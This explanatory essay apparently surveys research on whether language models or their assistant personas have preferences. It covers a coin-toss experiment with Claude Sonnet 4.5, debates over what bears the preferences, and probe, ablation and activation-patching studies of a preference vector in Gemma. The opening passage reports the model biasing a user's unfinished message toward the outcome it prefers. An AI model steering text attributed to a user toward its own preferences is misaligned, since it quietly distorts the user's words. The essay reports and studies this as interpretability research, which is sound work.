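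One experiment shows the Assistant's preferences affecting text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. If it landed heads, Claude would solve a probability problem, a task it likes. If it landed tails, Claude would write a script for poisoning a city's water supply. Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The same bias appeared across many variations of the experiment, but a version of the model without assistant training gave both results about equal probability.

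Marks and colleagues suggest that the model may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, that it may have learned to predict stories that go the Assistant's way, or that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes. Dumas favours the explanation that the persona steers the text towards what it prefers, even outside its own turn. Giving the model a different persona, such as an evil one, before the coin toss could help narrow this down. If the results were then biased towards what the evil persona prefers, the bias would belong to the current character. If they were still biased towards the Assistant's choice, the bias would be more firmly built into the weights.

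In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026), who both also worked on the preference vector study, set out the candidates more systematically. The weights are a poor candidate because they produce very different behaviour in different contexts. A piece of hardware is no better, because a company may process successive messages of one conversation in different cities and use one chip for many conversations at once. They think the strongest established candidate is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. They add two candidates based on personas, one limited to a single conversation and one that spans the model's conversations.

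The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that no lasting subject could exist in a conversation, because little besides the transcript connects one step of the model's processing to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores results from processing earlier tokens and uses them to process each new one. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token can receive information through 64,000 channels (8 in each of 80 layers, from each of 100 earlier tokens), and each channel carries 128 numbers. Whether this makes a conversation a subject is debatable, but a preference can persist in the stored results from one token to the next.

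They also distinguish two ways to choose between the candidates for what has the preferences, which correspond to the behavioural and mechanistic readings of preference. An interpretationist ascribes preferences to an entity if a simple, coherent set of preferences predicts its behaviour well. Gemma's weights fail this test, and a persona within a conversation does much better. A representationalist may agree, but will also look for an internal state with the right content and role. The preference vector may be such a state, and its score for a task depends on the persona, which also suggests that the preferences belong to the persona.

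Someone who only wants to forecast what Gemma will do can avoid the issue by stating the model and the prompt, but this is harder for someone who wants to know whether the system has interests. Gilg and colleagues say that a being for which things can go well or badly seems to need broadly consistent preferences, which personas have and models don't. They don't claim that their results show experiences or welfare in personas or models.

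### A preference, a summary or a step

The researchers fitted utilities to the model's choices, then trained the probe to predict those utilities from the model's activations. The method therefore partly guaranteed that they would find a direction that predicts the choices, as long as the activations held the necessary information in some simple form.

Suppose Gemma had separate internal features for maths, harm and tedium, and each affected its choices separately. A weighted sum of the three would predict the choices, and the probe would learn this sum. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction would slightly strengthen the maths feature and weaken the other two, so steering would also change Gemma's choices. But no part of Gemma would calculate the sum or respond to it. The preference vector would then summarise several causes, much like a utility function that an observer fits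 from outside.

Two further experiments in the paper help to test this. In the first, the researchers removed the direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe predicted preferences almost as well for familiar kinds of task, but far worse for unseen topics. Several directions therefore carry information about preferences, but only the original one seems to do so in a form that applies to any topic. If it were just a collection of separate features for particular topics, removing it wouldn't have had this effect.

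In the second, the researchers removed the direction while Gemma was choosing. Its choices stayed the same in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs, even when they removed it at layer 23, where steering works best. So Gemma can make its usual choices without this direction. The researchers think this is most likely because many other directions also contribute. They also say that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter. But removing random directions changed between about 4 and 25 per cent of choices, which makes that explanation less convincing.

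There is also some evidence about where information about the choice goes next. The researchers ran Gemma on the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of the user's message from one run into the other. This often reversed Gemma's choice, even when they copied only a single layer from 28 to 34. In the grid world, copying a single layer had never changed the model's move. When the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones before copying in the activations, the choice still changed 31 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent when the tasks stayed the same. These activations seem to record both the position of the chosen task and which task it is.

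This suggests that Gemma evaluates the tasks as it reads them, up to about layer 26, and a few layers later has a choice stored at the end of the message, from which it begins its reply. The preference vector would belong to the evaluation stage. On this evidence, it is most plausibly an intermediate step in Gemma's processing. Later processing responds to the score, so the vector is more than an observer's summary, but the choice doesn't depend on it alone. Under Cummins's conditions, the vector is a better candidate for a represented attitude than the chess program's queen instruction, because it is available to the rest of the system and changes with what the model has just read.

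The direction would be a stronger candidate if later layers used only the total score, regardless of which features of the task produced it. Researchers could test this by finding a dull maths problem and an unusually interesting shopping list with the same score, then checking whether Gemma is equally likely to choose either, and equally willing to do each when it is the only task offered. If Gemma consistently favoured the maths problem, some of its liking for maths would be affecting the choice without going through the score.
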